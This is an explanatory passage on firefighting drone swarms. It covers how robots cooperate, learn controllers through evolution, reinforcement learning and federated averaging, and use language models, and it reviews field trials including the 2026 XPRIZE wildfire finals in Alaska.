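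Drones that drop water together can put out fires that a single drone can't. Suppose a burning patch goes out only if it receives 40 litres within a minute, and each drone carries ten litres and needs six minutes for a round trip. Four drones arriving together can put the patch out, but one drone working alone never will. Seven drones can still put out only one patch at a time, which gives an $S_4$ of 0.57, and eight can put out two. A dispatcher with a working radio could also send four drones at once, so a successful joint drop doesn't show that the drones need to be a swarm.

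Drones that gather by local rules can get stuck like the stick-pulling robots. If four drones each find a different fire and wait for help, none of the fires gets enough water. A limit on waiting time would let the drones regroup, but the fires would keep growing while they waited.

The refill station sets a further limit. Hamann and Reina describe a standard model in which machines queue for a single repairman, who can fix only one at a time. The platform proposed by Ausonio and colleagues would have to service a drone every three seconds to keep 120 drones supplied. If the platform can't work any faster, 240 drones would deliver no more water than 120, and $S$ would halve.

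A group can also relay messages farther than a single drone can send them. A drone with a radio range of 2 km can't report a fire directly to a station 5 km away. Two relay drones spaced evenly between the drone and the station shorten each link to about 1.7 km, and the report arrives within seconds. However, a relayed report can draw too many drones away from the search. *Understanding the role of recruitment in collective robot foraging* lists such informational interference, along with physical and environmental interference, among the effects that determine whether robots benefit from alerting one another.

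If the two relays have to hover in place, they also stop searching, so the three drones search no more ground than one and $S$ for the search falls to a third. Without relays, the drone that found the fire could fly 3 km back into radio range, which takes two and a half minutes at 72 km/h. The relays are worth having only if saving those minutes matters more than the ground that two more drones could search.

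## How do robots learn and share what they have learned?

Engineers struggle to write a good rule by hand for whether a drone should relay a message, join a water drop or keep searching, because the choice depends on so many conditions. They can instead have a program search for a policy, the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Vásárhelyi and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to tune the constants in their flocking rules, while other methods learn the whole policy. These methods differ in where the learning happens and in what the robots send one another.

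| Method | Where the learning happens | What passes between robots |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution before deployment | In simulation | Nothing; each robot starts with a copy of the finished controller |
| Evolution on the robots | On each robot, during operation | Controller parameters, often with a score |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Usually in simulation, using data from the whole team | Nothing that changes the policy once the robots are in use |
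| Federated learning | On each robot, with regular merging | Model parameters, but no raw data |

### Evolving a controller in simulation

An evolutionary algorithm can produce a whole controller much as it tunes constants. It starts with random controllers, often small neural networks, and scores each one by running it in a simulated swarm. It then makes altered copies of the best for the next generation. The score, or fitness, measures what the group achieves, so nobody has to work out in advance which rules the individual robots should follow to achieve it.

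In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) evolved controllers for seven simulated robots that had to gather in one cluster. The arena was 3 metres square, and the robots could detect one another only within 25 cm. Each evolutionary run tested 200 controllers in each of 250 generations, with ten simulations of 250 seconds per controller. This amounts to almost four years of simulated time per run, which explains why researchers usually evolve controllers in simulation.

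A fitness score can steer the search away from good solutions, a problem known as deception. Suppose the score rewards water-carrying drones for staying close to a fire. The drones have to fly away to refill, so the score penalises a step they need to take to put the fire out.

Novelty search avoids this by ignoring fitness and rewarding controllers for making the swarm do something new. It scores a behaviour $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours so far:

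$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th most similar behaviour. Gomes and colleagues set $k$ to 15. In one version, they described each behaviour by the robots' average distance from the centre of the group, measured every five seconds.

With ordinary evolution, about 40% of the controllers failed to make the robots gather at all, compared with about 10% with novelty search. Novelty search also found a strategy in which the robots gather by first driving to the walls. Ordinary evolution missed it because robots at the walls are far apart, which lowers their fitness at first. The two methods still reached similar best final scores, because the fitness score for this task turned out not to be deceptive. Novelty search can waste effort on behaviours that are new but useless, so Gomes and colleagues also tested versions that combine novelty with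 fitness.

The robots in a swarm usually all run the same controller, whichever method produced it, so they share its flaws. A swarm of 100 drones may cope with losing ten, but if its controller mistakes the low sun for flames, all 100 will make that mistake at the same time.

### From the simulator to the robot

Vásárhelyi and colleagues encountered the reality gap with hand-written rules. Learning can widen the gap, because the algorithm searches for the behaviour that scores highest in the simulator, even if that behaviour depends on the simulator's errors.

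Small differences between robots matter too. In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the circling rule from the first section. Given the same full-speed command, three of their wheeled robots drove at 25.7, 27.0 and 28.2 cm/s. The group built such differences into a simple simulator and mapped the speeds and turning rates at which the robots should form a circle. Only five of nine physical experiments matched the prediction, but the map still helped the group choose settings that made six real robots circle within the first few attempts.

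One response to the reality gap is to give the learning algorithm less freedom. AutoMoDe, which Francesca and colleagues introduced in 2014, assembles a controller from ready-made modules, such as "move towards the light" or "stop", and picks the conditions for switching between them. With only these modules to combine, the algorithm has less opportunity to exploit quirks of the simulator. The team reported that the controllers transferred well to real e-pucks, and an engineer can read each controller as a small diagram. But the algorithm can't find a behaviour that its modules don't allow. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) examines whether such controllers also transfer to a different type of robot, a question that a fire service would face whenever it replaced its drones.

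*Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes simulating robots that are less capable than the real ones, so that the real robots can do everything the simulated ones did. This works only if extra ability does no harm. In the experiments by Talamali and colleagues, Kilobots with a longer communication range were worse at switching to a better site. Engineers who simulate a short range may therefore need to make the real robots ignore distant messages.

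### Evolution on the robots

Robots can also run the evolutionary process themselves. This is called embodied evolution, and Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto reviewed it in 2018. In a typical version, each robot tries a controller for a while, scores itself, and broadcasts the controller's parameters and the score. A robot that receives a better-scoring set adopts it, changes a few numbers at random and tries the result. Good controllers spread through the swarm without a central computer to compare them. The broadcasts can be short, since 100 one-byte parameters fit into 12 Kilobot messages.

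Ben Zion and colleagues used this kind of exchange in the robots mentioned earlier, which learned from one another to gather in the light. They experimented with up to 64 physical robots.

Robots that learn on their own hardware avoid the reality gap, but learning takes time and mistakes can damage the robots. Even if 100 drones tested different controllers at the same time, the 500,000 trials in one run by Gomes and colleagues would take two weeks of non-stop flight, and many early controllers would probably make their drones crash. A poor controller may also score well by luck, for example because its drone started beside a fire, and neighbouring drones then copy it. Longer trials reduce the effect of luck but slow down learning.

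Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) saved time by having each robot test controllers in a simulator on its own computer and share the best ones. Their small wheeled robots evolved a working controller in less than 15 minutes. The controllers were behaviour trees, which are branching lists of checks and actions, so the researchers could read one, understand it and improve it by hand. An on-board simulator brings back the reality gap, although the robots can quickly test a controller on real hardware.

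Learning during operation makes a swarm difficult to approve. A fire service may test a swarm in May and find that it runs different controllers by August. If two groups of robots lost contact, their controllers may also differ from each other. The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy before the final tests, so that the robots stop learning and keep the same version until a tested update replaces it. However, a frozen swarm can't adapt to new terrain in the middle of a fire, and that ability is the main reason for learning on the robots. For fires, retraining and retesting between seasons seems a better compromise. Even then, the group may behave differently in a new forest or with more drones, although no robot's policy has changed.

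### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours actions that lead to more reward. A common method, Q-learning, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates these values, because there are far too many possible views of a fire to list.

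When several robots learn together, each one's surroundings keep changing as the others change their behaviour. Researchers often respond by training the robots centrally, where the algorithm can use the experience of all the robots and information that no single robot could sense. Each robot then runs its own copy of the learned policy, using only its own observations.

Haksar and Schwager (2018), in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fighting Forest Fires*, trained a policy for drones that use only local information. In simulation, it outperformed a hand-tuned rule and worked with different forest sizes and numbers of drones. They also demonstrated it on mobile robots in a laboratory with a simulated fire.

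In *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance with Autonomous Aircraft using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2018) trained two simulated fixed-wing aircraft to follow the edge of a growing fire. Ten times a second, each aircraft increased or decreased its bank angle by 5°. In one version, each aircraft based this choice on its current view of the fire. In the other, the aircraft shared a map of where they had seen flames, and both received a reward whenever either found newly burning ground. The baseline was a planner that repeatedly calculated a good path a short time ahead. It had access to the fire's true position but planned each aircraft's path separately.

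The table gives the average reward for newly found burning ground. Higher is better, but only values in the same row are comparable.

| Shape of fire | Policy using current view | Policy using shared map | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3,141 | 3,154 | 2,726 |
| T-shape | 2,601 | 2,581 | 2,068 |
| Arc | 1,789 | 1,874 | 1,646 |

Both policies clearly beat the planner on the first two shapes. On the arc, the policy using the shared map led by 228 points and the one using the current view by 143. Each average has a reported uncertainty of about 100 points either way, so the smaller lead could be due to chance. Part of the gain came from coordination, because the two aircraft flew close together under the planner, while the learned policies sent them to opposite sides of the fire. The policies did poorly on fires with an open edge, such as the arc, until Julian and Kochenderfer added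 open shapes to the training data.

Four aircraft using their current view collected only 13% more reward than two, so $S_2(4)$, in the previous section's notation, was 0.56. The study was done entirely in simulation. The sensors were perfect, and the aircraft could not collide because each flew at its own altitude.

*Safe Coordination of Human-Robot Firefighting Teams* (2019) trained a reinforcement-learning policy as a baseline for wildfire tracking but left it out of the results because the policy learned nothing useful. Each drone's reward depended on the uncertainty of the entire map, which one drone's actions barely change, and this may have been part of the problem.

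### Which drone made the difference?

If eight drones fight a fire and all receive the same reward, a drone that dropped its water on bare rock learns the same lesson as one that stopped the flames. Working out each robot's contribution is the credit assignment problem. One solution is the difference reward, which compares the team's result with what it would have been without one member's action:

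$$d_i = r(x, P, \xi) - r(x, P^{-i}, \xi)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the fire, $P$ is the set of all the team's suppression actions, and $P^{-i}$ is the same set without the action of member $i$. The symbol $\xi$ stands for the random events in that step, such as which cells catch fire. The reward $r$ is the negative of the additional burning. Both calculations use the same random events, so no member gets credit for favourable wind.

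Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, compared shared rewards with difference rewards in a simulator that can replay any moment of a fire. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fought a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each saw its surroundings and a coarse summary of the whole fire, but not its teammates' positions. The average time that cells burned, as a percentage of a cap, was 26.6% when the team trained with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of training runs with matching random seeds. They also did better than a simpler reward for treating cells at or next to the flames.

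Exact difference rewards require a simulator that can replay events, so many methods train a second neural network, called a critic, to estimate each member's credit. In Moghaddasi's experiment, such a critic did no better than the shared reward. Four such critics predicted the team's overall result well but exaggerated the effect of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. For example, suppose a change of wind shifts the result by 100 points and a single water drop shifts it by one. A critic that is typically wrong by five points predicts the result well, but its error is five times the effect of the drop.

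With difference rewards, two aircraft that wet the same cells each receive no reward, even if their water stopped the fire, because removing either one would not change the outcome. These rewards also work only where the simulator is accurate, since nobody can replay a real fire without one of the aircraft.

### Learned policies and written rules

Dutceac and Vizitiu (2025), in *An Integrated MADQN–Heuristic Framework for Swarm Robotic Fire Detection and Extinguishing*, combined a learned policy with a hand-written rule. The rule uses two virtual pheromones, one that attracts drones to fires and one that repels them from ground they have already searched. At every step, each drone takes its move from either the rule or the learned policy, with equal probability.

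A simulated run succeeded if the burning stayed below a set limit after 600 steps. The combination succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, the written rule alone in 10, a random search with occasional long flights in 3, and the learned policy alone in 2. Twenty runs are too few to show that the combination is better than the written rule alone. The comparison also doesn't include the written rule mixed with random moves, so any benefit may come from the randomness, which could free drones stuck in a crowd.

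The learned policy may have performed poorly on its own because its training was short. Dutceac and Vizitiu trained it for only 50 episodes, and argue that this was enough because each drone sees a small area and has only eight possible moves. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) uses 150,000 episodes for a different task, training a central coordinator that assigns tactics to a fleet of firefighting aircraft. Dutceac and Vizitiu acknowledge that their drones need reliable communication to keep a common pheromone map, and that the simulation leaves out inertia and the effect of wind on flight.

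Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief*, removed all communication between the robots. They first trained a policy to imitate a central controller that sees everything, then trained a second network to estimate the team's state by watching one outsider that reacts to the team, as prey reacts to hunters. Each robot runs both networks and can observe only one thing at a time. Because all the robots watch the same outsider, their estimates tend to agree.

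In a simulated firefighting task, teams using this method succeeded in 71.0% of 1,000 episodes. Success fell to 49.3% when robots instead predicted the movements of teammates they couldn't see, and rose to 98.6% when every robot could observe everything. Most failures therefore came from missing information rather than a poor policy. The outsiders behaved in the same fixed way in training and testing, so the method might do worse if their behaviour changed. In a real forest, smoke or a ridge could also hide the outsider from some of the drones.

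None of these studies flew a learned policy over a real fire, and only Haksar and Schwager report a test on physical robots.

### Merging what the robots have learned

In federated learning, robots train copies of one model on their own data and share only the resulting parameters. McMahan and colleagues introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017 with mobile phones in mind. A server sends the current model to every device, each device trains it on local data, and the server averages the results:

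$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the set of parameters from robot $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total for all $K$ robots. Suppose three drones have trained on 100, 300 and 600 images, and their values for one parameter are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.44.

Averaging combines the experience of all the drones, whereas evolution on the robots replaces one controller with another. Averaging suits the software that recognises fire in camera images, because what one drone learns over pine forest can help a drone that has flown only over scrub. The images need correct labels, so somebody has to confirm which alarms were real.

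Robots send far less data when they share a network's parameters instead of video. The network that Dutceac and Vizitiu used has about 585,000 parameters, which take up 2.3 megabytes at four bytes each. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up almost a thousand times as much. But sending the parameters once would still take about an hour over a LoRa link at 5 kilobits per second, compared with two seconds over Wi-Fi at 10 megabits per second. Drones would therefore do better to merge their models at the station than while flying over the fire.

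A swarm is meant to work without a central component such as the server. Robots can instead average their parameters with those of their neighbours, but then different parts of the swarm may use different models for a while. Averaging also spreads mistakes. The drone with 600 images contributes 60% of the new model, so if it has labelled hot rocks as fires, every drone becomes more likely to raise false alarms. Somebody could also send false updates on purpose. The service can guard against both by testing each merged model on a fixed set of confirmed fires and false alarms before any drone uses it.

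### Language models as programmers and pilots

A large language model, which can write text and code, can also supply a robot's policy. It can write a controller before the flight, or each robot can consult a model during the flight and exchange plans with other robots in ordinary language. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) demonstrated both uses in LLM2Swarm. Robots that consulted a model could recognise several kinds of anomaly that nobody had described to them in advance, which might help drones at a fire.

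Language models have so far worked better for steering groups of robots when they write the controller in advance than when they choose every move. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, finds that in the most successful systems the model produces something lasting, such as a Python program, which conventional software then runs. Performance falls sharply when robots query the model for every move, especially among obstacles or in groups of more than a handful. The models make errors with coordinates and geometric instructions, and each added robot gives them more text to process.

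SwarmBench (2025) tested language models on five group tasks in a simulated grid, with each agent limited to a local view and local messages. The models coordinated to some extent but planned poorly over longer periods. They are now more than a year old, and newer models may plan better. Delay is also a problem. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres before it can act.

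According to the survey, LLM-Flock produced stable flocking on physical drones. Each drone's language model proposes a plan, which the drone then repeatedly adjusts under the influence of its neighbours. *GenSwarm* (2025) uses a language model to write the control program for a group of robots. A second model reviews a video of the result, according to the survey, which describes this kind of feedback as an unsolved problem.

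People can also freeze a written controller and read it before anyone uses it. *CommandSwarm* (2026) turns a spoken or typed command into a behaviour tree. It translates the command, filters out unsafe requests and has a language model write the tree. The software then checks that the tree is well formed and contains only actions from an approved list. The check would stop a drone from attempting an unknown manoeuvre, but it can't show that permitted actions will work well together. A tree that sends every drone to refill at the same moment could pass, and it would leave the fire unattended for most of each six-minute round trip.

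## What have these systems done in field tests?

On real wildfires, drones still work mostly as scouts. US federal agencies use them to map fires, find hot spots and ignite controlled burns, according to *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026). Groups of drones that both find and attack fires have flown mainly over fires lit for tests. Footage of a trial can't show whether the drones are a swarm, so we have to find out who or what assigned the tasks in each trial.

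### One large aircraft in Cornwall

In 2024, the British aircraft maker Windracers held a trial in Cornwall with the universities of Bristol and Sheffield and Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service. Bristol contributed software for coordinating aircraft, and Sheffield software for recognising fires in images. The partners flew one large aircraft and a few small drones over small controlled fires. The large aircraft was the type that Tzoumas and colleagues had simulated.

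In those simulations, the aircraft divided the map among themselves. The Cornwall trial used a single aircraft, so it couldn't test that rule. It could test things the simulations leave out, such as whether an airborne camera detects a real flame and how a fire crew works alongside the aircraft. A larger swarm would depend on both, but success with one large aircraft is no evidence that 20 of them would divide a region well.

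### Ten minutes to find a fire and put it out

Some of the same researchers took part in a much harder test in Alaska in June 2026. XPRIZE, a US non-profit that runs prize competitions, had launched an $11 million wildfire contest in 2023, with one track for detecting fires from space and another for autonomous response on the ground and in the air. In the second track, a system had to detect a high-risk fire anywhere in 1,000 km² of difficult terrain and suppress it completely within 10 minutes of ignition, while leaving decoy fires alone (XPRIZE, 2026). To choose a winner, the judges would also assess each system's technical readiness and whether it could work on a larger scale, according to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*.

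The area and the deadline match the example in the first section, where four drone stations were enough if fixed sensors raised the alarm. That calculation gave the whole ten minutes to the flight. If detecting and confirming the fire takes $t$ minutes of the total $T$, the number of stations is at least

$$n \ge \frac{A}{\pi v^2 (T-t)^2}$$

where $A$ is the area and $v$ is the speed of the drones. At 72 km/h, or 1.2 km a minute, 1,000 km² needs at least three stations if the alarm is instant. It needs at least 14 if the alarm takes six minutes and 56 if it takes eight. These are minimum values, because circles around the stations have to overlap to leave no gaps. Faster detection therefore saves far more equipment than it might seem to.

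The number of stations needed also depends on the order of the flights. If a scout has to reach the fire and confirm it before a second drone leaves the same station with water, each drone can fly only half as far in the remaining time, so covering the same area takes four times as many stations. Sending both drones at once avoids the delay, but every false alarm then also takes a water carrier away from its station.

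### From 13 systems to three

XPRIZE tested 13 systems in the field in late 2025, before the finals. The University of Maryland's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss* describes one of these tests, in which a drone hovered about 14 metres above a burning wood pallet and put out the fire by dropping a liquid payload that burst above the flames. A human operator aimed the drone, using video from a second drone higher up to position it. The team had located identical pallet fires to within a metre, but it didn't reach the finals.

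PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026) announced in January that five teams had reached the XPRIZE finals. Two of them, Data Blanket and FireSwarm Solutions, dropped out before the tests. FireSwarm's co-founder told Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, that the company had raised money and wanted to concentrate on selling its system. AURA Foresight, which combined two former semifinalist teams from Britain and Australia, took a vacant place a few weeks before the finals.

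That made four teams, but a third original finalist, Wildfire Quest, then withdrew in Alaska. The team, a partnership between Californian high-school students and professional drone companies, had designed a capsule for its fire suppressant, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not approve it. The team replaced the capsule with vacuum-sealed bags that dropped through a trapdoor, then withdrew hours before its test. XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why. Dryad Networks, a German company, had to postpone its own test because equipment arrived late. Permits and freight, which simulations leave out, did much to shape the finals.

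Only Dryad, AURA Foresight and the US defence company Anduril completed the finals. Each team had to watch the area for eight hours and respond to up to three controlled fires, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). Volunteers from the University of Alaska lit barbecues and campfires as decoys and stood by to put out any fire the machines missed.

### Who sent the drones?

All three teams used ground sensors to reduce how much their drones had to search. They differed in how they got a drone above the fire after an alarm.

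Anduril watched the area with an infrared sensor on a tower and with vertical-takeoff aircraft. A program called Lattice Fire combined their detections into a single picture of the area. Once the program had confirmed a fire, it sent the nearest Ghost-X, a drone carrying balls of fire retardant. The Ghost-X checked the fire's position with its own infrared sensor on the way and could adjust its approach. Each drone flew itself, but Lattice Fire assigned the drones and their destinations, so Anduril's system was a centrally tasked fleet.

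AURA Foresight used equipment that anyone can buy. Its cameras stood on boom lifts and watched for smoke. Each pixel in a camera image corresponds to a direction, so the software can follow a line in that direction until it meets the ground on a digital height map. This method, called ray casting, gives a fire's bearing accurately but its distance poorly. On flat ground, the error in distance is roughly

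$$\Delta D \approx \frac{D^2\,\delta}{H}$$

where $D$ is the distance to the fire, $H$ is the height of the camera and $\delta$ is the error in the viewing angle, in radians. Suppose a camera 30 metres up sees a fire 5 km away and its angle is off by 0.05°. The estimated position is then off by about 4 metres sideways but by about 730 metres in distance. A second camera solves most of this problem, because the software can use the point where the two bearings cross.

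AURA's system then sent a small drone with a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder to check whether the fire was real or a decoy. If it was real, coordination software directed larger drones, which carried suppressant in balloons. The University of Sheffield (2026), whose engineers worked on the project's computer vision, calls the drones a robot swarm. The University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* also calls them a swarm, names Tzoumas as one of the team's leaders and gives the test area as 700 km². XPRIZE, however, describes software that manages a fleet, which fits central tasking better than local rules.

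Dryad set out 170 solar-powered sensors to try to detect fires before they produced visible smoke. The sensors detect gases from smouldering material and pass messages to one another through a mesh network. An alarm launched one drone to locate and confirm the fire, and a second drone then dropped the suppressant. Because this sequence was fixed, the drones had no tasks to divide among themselves. The mesh is the most decentralised part of the system, but Şahin's definition of a swarm excludes networks of fixed sensors.

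The number of sensors also affects the timing. If 170 sensors stood in a regular square grid over 1,000 km², they would be about 2.4 km apart, and a fire could start up to 1.7 km from the nearest one. In a breeze of 3 metres per second, gas takes nine and a half minutes to drift that far, and it reaches the sensor only if the wind blows towards it. For a fire in the worst position, nearly all of the ten minutes would pass before any drone took off.

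### What happened in Alaska

Anduril failed to detect either of its first two fires. With less than two hours of its test left, the judges let it choose between withdrawing, demonstrating only its suppression drones, and trying to detect one more fire. Anduril chose to try again. Mouallem describes a team struggling to reconcile its machines' readings. Sending every reading to one program removes the need for robots to vote, but the program must still handle conflicting readings.

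XPRIZE's recap and award announcement do not give results for individual fires, so the outcome of Anduril's third attempt is uncertain. It probably went better than the first two, because XPRIZE later gave Anduril a bonus prize for rapid and precise detection. But it can't have fully satisfied the judges, because nobody won the grand prize.

Dryad Networks (2026) reported in September that its system had detected and verified the target fire within 12 minutes and had ignored the decoys. The limit for the whole task, including putting the fire out, was ten minutes. The company also reported that its second drone had hit the fire accurately with suppressant, but it did not claim that the drone had put the fire out. In July it had announced that its drones had "located and attacked" the fire, also without claiming that they had put it out, though its chief executive called extinguishing fires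 before they become catastrophic "a reality".

According to XPRIZE, AURA Foresight, which came third, met the ten-minute limit for detection. XPRIZE does not credit either of the other teams with this, so AURA has the clearest published result for finding a fire in time. XPRIZE's summary of AURA's achievement mentions only detection.

The judges awarded $3.5 million in this track. Anduril received $2.2 million, made up of $1.2 million for first place and a $1 million bonus prize for accurate detection. Dryad received $800,000 for second place and AURA $500,000 for third. Dryad's announcement gives the total as $2.5 million because it leaves out the bonus. These awards recognised progress on parts of the task. XPRIZE praised Anduril for connecting its cameras, sensors and drones through one program, and Dryad for running the whole sequence without human help.

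There were too few fires to measure any system's reliability. A system that puts out 37% of fires would put out three in a row about one time in 20. Anduril's misses are also limited evidence, because a system that detects 78% of fires would miss two in a row about one time in 20. An eight-hour test with up to three fires can show that a system isn't ready, but fire services would need many more fires to compare two systems that both work most of the time.

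XPRIZE now plans 12 to 15 months of work to help the teams turn their prototypes into usable products. Dryad expects to run pilots of its drones in 2027 and to sell them from 2028.

### Foam from five drones

Seneca, a Californian company, designs its drones to fight fires in groups of five. The Aspen Fire Protection District in Colorado plans to be the first fire department to operate them without the company's staff, according to the NPR report *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* on KJZZ. CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, held a test in July 2026, and firefighters in San Bernardino have also looked at the drones.

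Each drone measures about 3 by 3.7 metres. In a demonstration in Aspen, a volunteer firefighter controlled one. A person chooses the target, and the software measures the distance to the fire and the wind speed to work out the angle and speed at which to release water or retardant. Five such drones working side by side would still be a centrally tasked fleet unless they decided among themselves which part of the fire each should attack.

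The five drones can carry 500 to 1,000 US gallons of "finished" foam between them. Finished foam is mostly air, so it is much lighter than water, 500 gallons of which would weigh 1.9 tonnes, or about 380 kg per drone. If the foam takes up ten times the volume of the liquid in it, an assumed but ordinary value, the drones carry 190 to 380 litres of liquid in total. The platform that Ausonio and colleagues imagined would deliver 400 litres every minute and hold about 70 metres of a low-intensity fire. Foam may work better than the same amount of water, but one load from five drones is still small.

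Aspen's firefighters accept this limit. Andy Fisher, the district's deputy chief, wants to send the drones to smouldering lightning strikes in hard-to-reach places, before crews arrive and before the wind picks up. Fully loaded, the drones have a range of 8 to 16 km, but the FAA's permission requires someone to keep each drone in sight at all times, so a strike behind a ridge would need an observer near it.

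Aspen Fire puts the cost at about $2.5 million over five years, which private donors will pay. Stuart Landesberg, Seneca's founder, says the drones are the next best thing to a helicopter at a hundredth of the cost. Fire services need to know the cost per fire put out, which nobody can calculate until the drones have fought enough real fires.

When NPR reported on Aspen's plans, Seneca had tested the drones only on prescribed burns in California, with its own staff supporting them. A prescribed burn is an easier test than a wildfire because the crew chooses the place, the day and the wind conditions. Joe Stutler, a firefighter for nearly 60 years who has no connection with Seneca or Aspen Fire, would like to try the drones and hopes they could work at night, when crewed aircraft often can't fly. But he told NPR he had not seen any results. He has rarely seen even 3,000 gallons of water dropped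 from an aircraft put out a fire, and he expects to need people on the ground however well the drones work.

### Forests, offices and gas leaks

Researchers working on other hazards have let local rules determine more of the swarm's behaviour, usually in drones too small to carry water. In *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (2022), Zhou, Wen and colleagues flew ten palm-sized drones through a dense bamboo forest without satellite positioning or a map made in advance. Each drone estimated its own movement from its camera and motion sensors, mapped the obstacles around it and planned a path within milliseconds. It then broadcast the path so the others could plan around it.

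Delays do less harm when a drone broadcasts its planned path rather than its position, which soon goes out of date. Neighbours can use the path to work out where the drone should be now. If the drone has to swerve, it must broadcast a new path.

The drones found their own way through the forest, but only to destinations the researchers had chosen. Smoke would also interfere with the cameras the drones used to avoid trees and estimate their own movement.

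Drones can avoid one another with even less communication. In *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network that steers a drone directly from the distances its camera measures. Several drones with this network coordinated without messages or a central planner. Each drone's onboard computer cost 21 dollars. A single drone reached 20 metres per second in a real forest, but this does not show that a group could safely fly as fast.

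McGuire, De Wagter and colleagues (2019) sent drones weighing 33 grams into an unknown building in *Minimal navigation solution for a swarm of tiny flying robots to explore an unknown environment*. Such a small drone can't carry a computer that builds a detailed map, so the researchers gave it a simpler method:

1. Each drone sets off from the starting point in a different preferred direction.
2. When it meets a wall, it follows the wall until it can continue in its preferred direction.
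3. It exchanges short messages with the others to avoid collisions and to keep them from searching in the same direction.
4. To return, it moves towards a radio beacon at the starting point by following the increase in signal strength.

Six drones explored about 80% of the open rooms in an office building in six minutes. The team had placed human-shaped figures in the building as victims for the drones to find. One drone reached a victim but brought back no pictures because its camera had failed. Another drone photographed the same victim. Supporters of swarms promise this kind of robustness, but here it depended on two drones visiting the same place, which an efficient search would normally avoid.

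*Sniffy Bug* (Duisterhof, Li and colleagues, 2021) used similar small drones to look for a gas leak. The drones explored a cluttered indoor space until one of them detected gas, then switched to particle swarm optimisation, the method Innocente and Grasso used in their simulated fires, with gas readings in place of temperatures. Gas drifts in patches, so a drone may get a strong reading some distance from the leak. The researchers tuned the search settings with an evolutionary algorithm in simulated rooms with simulated gas, and the tuned version did better than hand-picked settings in real flights. Unlike the fire simulations, the experiment tested a decentralised search for a source with physical drones, but the source didn't spread and the drones didn't have to stop it.

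In underground rescue, rock blocks radio signals, much as a ridge does above ground. In the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams of robots had an hour to find 40 objects in a course built inside a cavern. The two best teams scored 23 points each. One person supervised each team and could assign tasks, but the robots kept exploring by themselves when they lost contact. They could also drop radio relays as they moved. Zhou and Hunt later proposed a similar combination of central tasking and local autonomy for warehouses.

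The largest of the newer outdoor experiments dealt with traffic rather than a hazard. In *Decentralized Traffic Management of Autonomous Drones* (2024), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues flew 100 drones at once inside a circle with a radius of 125 metres, and each drone resolved its own conflicts with the others. That is about 490 m² of ground per drone, or an average spacing of roughly 22 metres. The drones carried no payload and fought no fires, but the result is relevant to firefighting because similar crowding is likely wherever water-carrying drones share a refill station.

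### How many of these systems are swarms?

The table compares the trials by who or what assigned the tasks. For the XPRIZE finalists, it describes how each system works in normal operation.

| System | Who or what assigned tasks | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornwall trial, 2024 | Coordination software, with one large aircraft to direct | Small controlled fires | Demonstration |
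| University of Maryland, 2025 | An operator | Wood pallet fire | Fire put out |
| Anduril, 2026 | Central software | Controlled fires | First two fires missed; bonus prize for detection |
| Dryad, 2026 | A fixed sequence that a sensor alarm starts | Controlled fires | Fire verified in 12 minutes or less; suppressant hit it |
| AURA Foresight, 2026 | Coordination software, apparently central | Controlled fires | Fire detected within 10 minutes |
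| Seneca | Firefighters; software aims | Prescribed burns | No success rate |
| Zhou, Wen and colleagues | Researchers set destinations; each drone plans its path | Bamboo forest | Ten drones flew through |
| McGuire and colleagues | Local rules | Office with dummy victims | About 80% of open rooms explored in six minutes |
| Duisterhof and colleagues | Local rules and a shared best reading | Indoor gas source | Tuned rule beat hand-picked settings |
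| Balázs and colleagues | Local rules for resolving conflicts | Crowded airspace | 100 drones flew at once |

None of the wildfire trials demonstrated a swarm as Şahin defines the term. AURA Foresight comes closest in its aims, since its members have worked on swarm methods for years and want the system to grow to dozens of drones. But its published results are about cameras that detect fires, not drones that divide up work.

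The rules of the XPRIZE finals gave teams little reason to build a swarm. XPRIZE judged speed, accuracy, autonomy and the effect on the fire. It also barred human intervention, but a central program can meet that requirement as well as a swarm can. With one small fire at a time and working radio links, a program that knows every drone's position can send the nearest one. Local control would be more valuable if several fires burned at once, or if the judges switched off the control station after the first alarm. A fire service could add both conditions to a trial without changing anything else.

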